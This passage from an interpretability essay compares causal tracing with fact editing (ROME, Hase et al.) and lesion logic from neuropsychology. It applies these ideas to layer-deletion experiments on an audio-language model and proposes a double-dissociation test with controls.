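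The questions are synthetic and all the models come from one family, so the depths are specific to Laya. Link blocking also can't show what happens inside an MLP. But the method would suit the Thinker. A researcher could block attention from the text to the sound in one window of layers at a time and leave the processing of the written question intact.

### Finding a fact and changing it

The gap between locating information and controlling it has a well-known precedent. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the form of activation patching that Liu and colleagues later used on the Space Needle prompt. Meng's team used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and garbled the subject by adding noise to its vectors.

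Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through MLPs in the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues concluded that those MLPs store facts. They built an editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of one such MLP to replace a fact. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location.

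Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They edited facts at different layers of another text model, GPT-J, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little effect. Once they accounted for the layer edited, the tracing result added almost nothing to their predictions of success.

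Tracing and editing can point to different layers because tracing identifies which state is enough to restore the usual answer, while editing tests where a new signal can override it. If a model normally retrieves the Space Needle's city, Seattle, in layer 15, an editor can still make it answer "Rome" by writing a strong enough signal into the residual stream at layer 5 or layer 20.

Researchers still use tracing, but recent work draws narrower conclusions from it. Khan and colleagues use patching to find which states are sufficient for a decision, and blocking and ablation to find what the decision depends on. Jiang cites Hase and colleagues as a precedent for the gap between the best layer to read from and the most fragile layer. Jiang also cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, so a successful edit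 is weak evidence about which pathway the intact network uses.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced many of these problems long before anyone deleted a layer. They try to infer how the brain is organised from what patients can and cannot do after an injury. If damage impairs one ability and spares another, this is a single dissociation. If different damage in another patient has the opposite effect, the two cases form a double dissociation. For example, some stroke patients speak haltingly but understand most of what they hear, while others speak fluently but understand little.

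A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder. Suppose two tasks use the same resource, and one needs 80% of it while the other needs 30%. Any injury that leaves half of the resource ruins the harder task and spares the easier one. A layer deletion that destroys long mathematical solutions but not multiple-choice answers could be an example. A double dissociation is stronger evidence because no injury to the shared resource could ruin the easier task and spare the harder one.

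Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain or network has a separate part for each ability. Plaut made this point with artificial networks in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). Damage to one set of connections impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, although neither set was devoted to one kind of word.

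In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested lesion methods on the MOS 6502, an early computer chip whose workings engineers already understand. They simulated the chip with 3,510 transistors, disabled each one in turn, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. About 1,560 of the lesions made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games.

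Some lesions stopped only one game, but no transistor is specific to a game. Each helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game may depend on a case of that operation that the others never use. A researcher following the usual logic might still mislabel the transistors involved "Donkey Kong transistors". The critical layers for mathematics could be mislabeled in the same way. Deleting layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B ruined its arithmetic but also unbalanced the parentheses in its code, so "the arithmetic layer" would be a poor name for it.

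### Separating input reading from output delivery

The results for the Kennedy clip look like a double dissociation. Without L1, the Thinker no longer formed "assassination" from the sound but still gave a valid answer. Without L47, it formed the concept but gave no valid answer.

However, half of this pattern follows from the order of the layers. Deleting L47 cannot change what L0 to L46 compute at the audio positions, so the concept was bound to form there. Only the other half, the valid answer without L1, could have come out differently, and the evidence for it comes from one clip.

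A real test would need two tasks that both end in an answer, so that either deletion could affect either task. One should require difficult hearing but an easy answer, such as answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether a faint sound is a dog. The other should require no hearing but a difficult answer, such as copying several printed words in a strict format. The L0 deletion should leave the text positions unchanged.

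| Deletion | Faint sound, one-word answer | Printed words, strict format |
|---|---|---|
| L0, at the audio positions | Large drop | Little change |
| L47, at every position | Little change | Large drop |

The intact model should do about equally well on both tasks, and well enough that its score on each can fall. The experimenter would need enough examples, preferably scored on a continuous scale, to show that the tasks differ reliably in both rows and in opposite directions.

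One control would bypass L1 and L46 in the same way, to test whether neighbouring layers have the same effects. Another would use Kousar and Zia's shuffled shift, to test whether any disturbance at that depth is enough to produce them. If deleting L47 lowered both scores equally, the experiment would not have separated delivery from hearing. L47 could still be needed for delivery, since both tasks require an answer.
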